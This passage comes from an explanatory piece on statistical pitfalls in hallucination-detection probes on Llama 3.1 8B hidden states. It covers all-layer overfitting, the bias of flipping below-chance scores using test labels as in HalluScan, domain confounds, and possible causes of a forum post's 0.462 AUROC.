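Step 6 matters for the forum result because the probe used every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 dimensions each, so joining them would give 131,072 numbers per prompt for at most a few thousand examples. This makes overfitting likely, and layers with large norms would dominate. Both problems push a score towards 0.5 rather than below it, and rounding can do the same when the probe runs at low precision. But they could hide a real signal, and then chance or a small bias would determine whether the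 score falls above or below 0.5.

### Flipping the sign afterwards

Reversing a probe's predictions turns a score of 0.462 into 0.538, which seems an easy fix for a probe that is reliably wrong. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods for detecting hallucinations in 600 finished answers from four small models. Three of the six, including semantic entropy and a language model acting as judge, gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers. After seeing these results, Cherif reversed the three methods by replacing each score with 1 minus the score.

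The decision to flip uses the test labels, so the flipped score is no longer a fair test. If a researcher reverses every result below 0.5, a useless probe can never appear worse than chance. Its expected score becomes

0.5 + 0.8 × SE

which is 0.53 for 100 errors and 100 correct answers. Combined with a search for the best of 32 independent layers, the option to flip raises the expected score of useless probes from 0.58 to about 0.60.

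Flipping a probe's scores does the most harm when the low AUROC is an artifact. In the leave-one-out example, flipping turns an AUROC of 0 into a perfect 1, although the probe ignores the hidden states. In use, the probe would be trained only once and would give every prompt the same risk. When a confound reverses between the training and test sets, the flipped probe fits the test set but would do badly on prompts that resemble the training data.

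The inversion in *HalluScan* could have a similar cause. Hallucination rates differed by a factor of 37 between its three domains, so the pooled score largely reflects differences between domains. A detector that gives high scores to a domain with few hallucinations would look inverted even if it ranked the answers within each domain correctly. Flipping its scores would then make the ranking worse within every domain.

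Reversing the sign of a probe's scores is legitimate if an identifiable coding mistake caused the below-chance result. If the direction is uncertain for another reason, the researcher can choose it on validation data, then score the probe once on held-out questions.

### The causes the forum post leaves open

The post rules out very few explanations for the score of 0.462. Chance alone is enough to explain it if the test set had about 500 questions. A sign error is possible, but the corrected score would still be only 0.538. A reversed confound is plausible because the post's data combine several question sets and its other failed probe had learned to tell datasets apart. A cross-validation artifact is also possible if the author pooled predictions from folds with different shares of errors. Confound correction is an unlikely cause because the post doesn't mention any.

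The author's explanation could still be partly right. If this probe found little in the prompt states, its expected score was close to 0.5, and any of these causes could have lowered the measured score to 0.462. But the poor result may be due to the probe rather than the timing. A rerun on the same questions, with one validated layer, the same share of errors in every fold and a reported test size, would show whether the prompt states predict errors.
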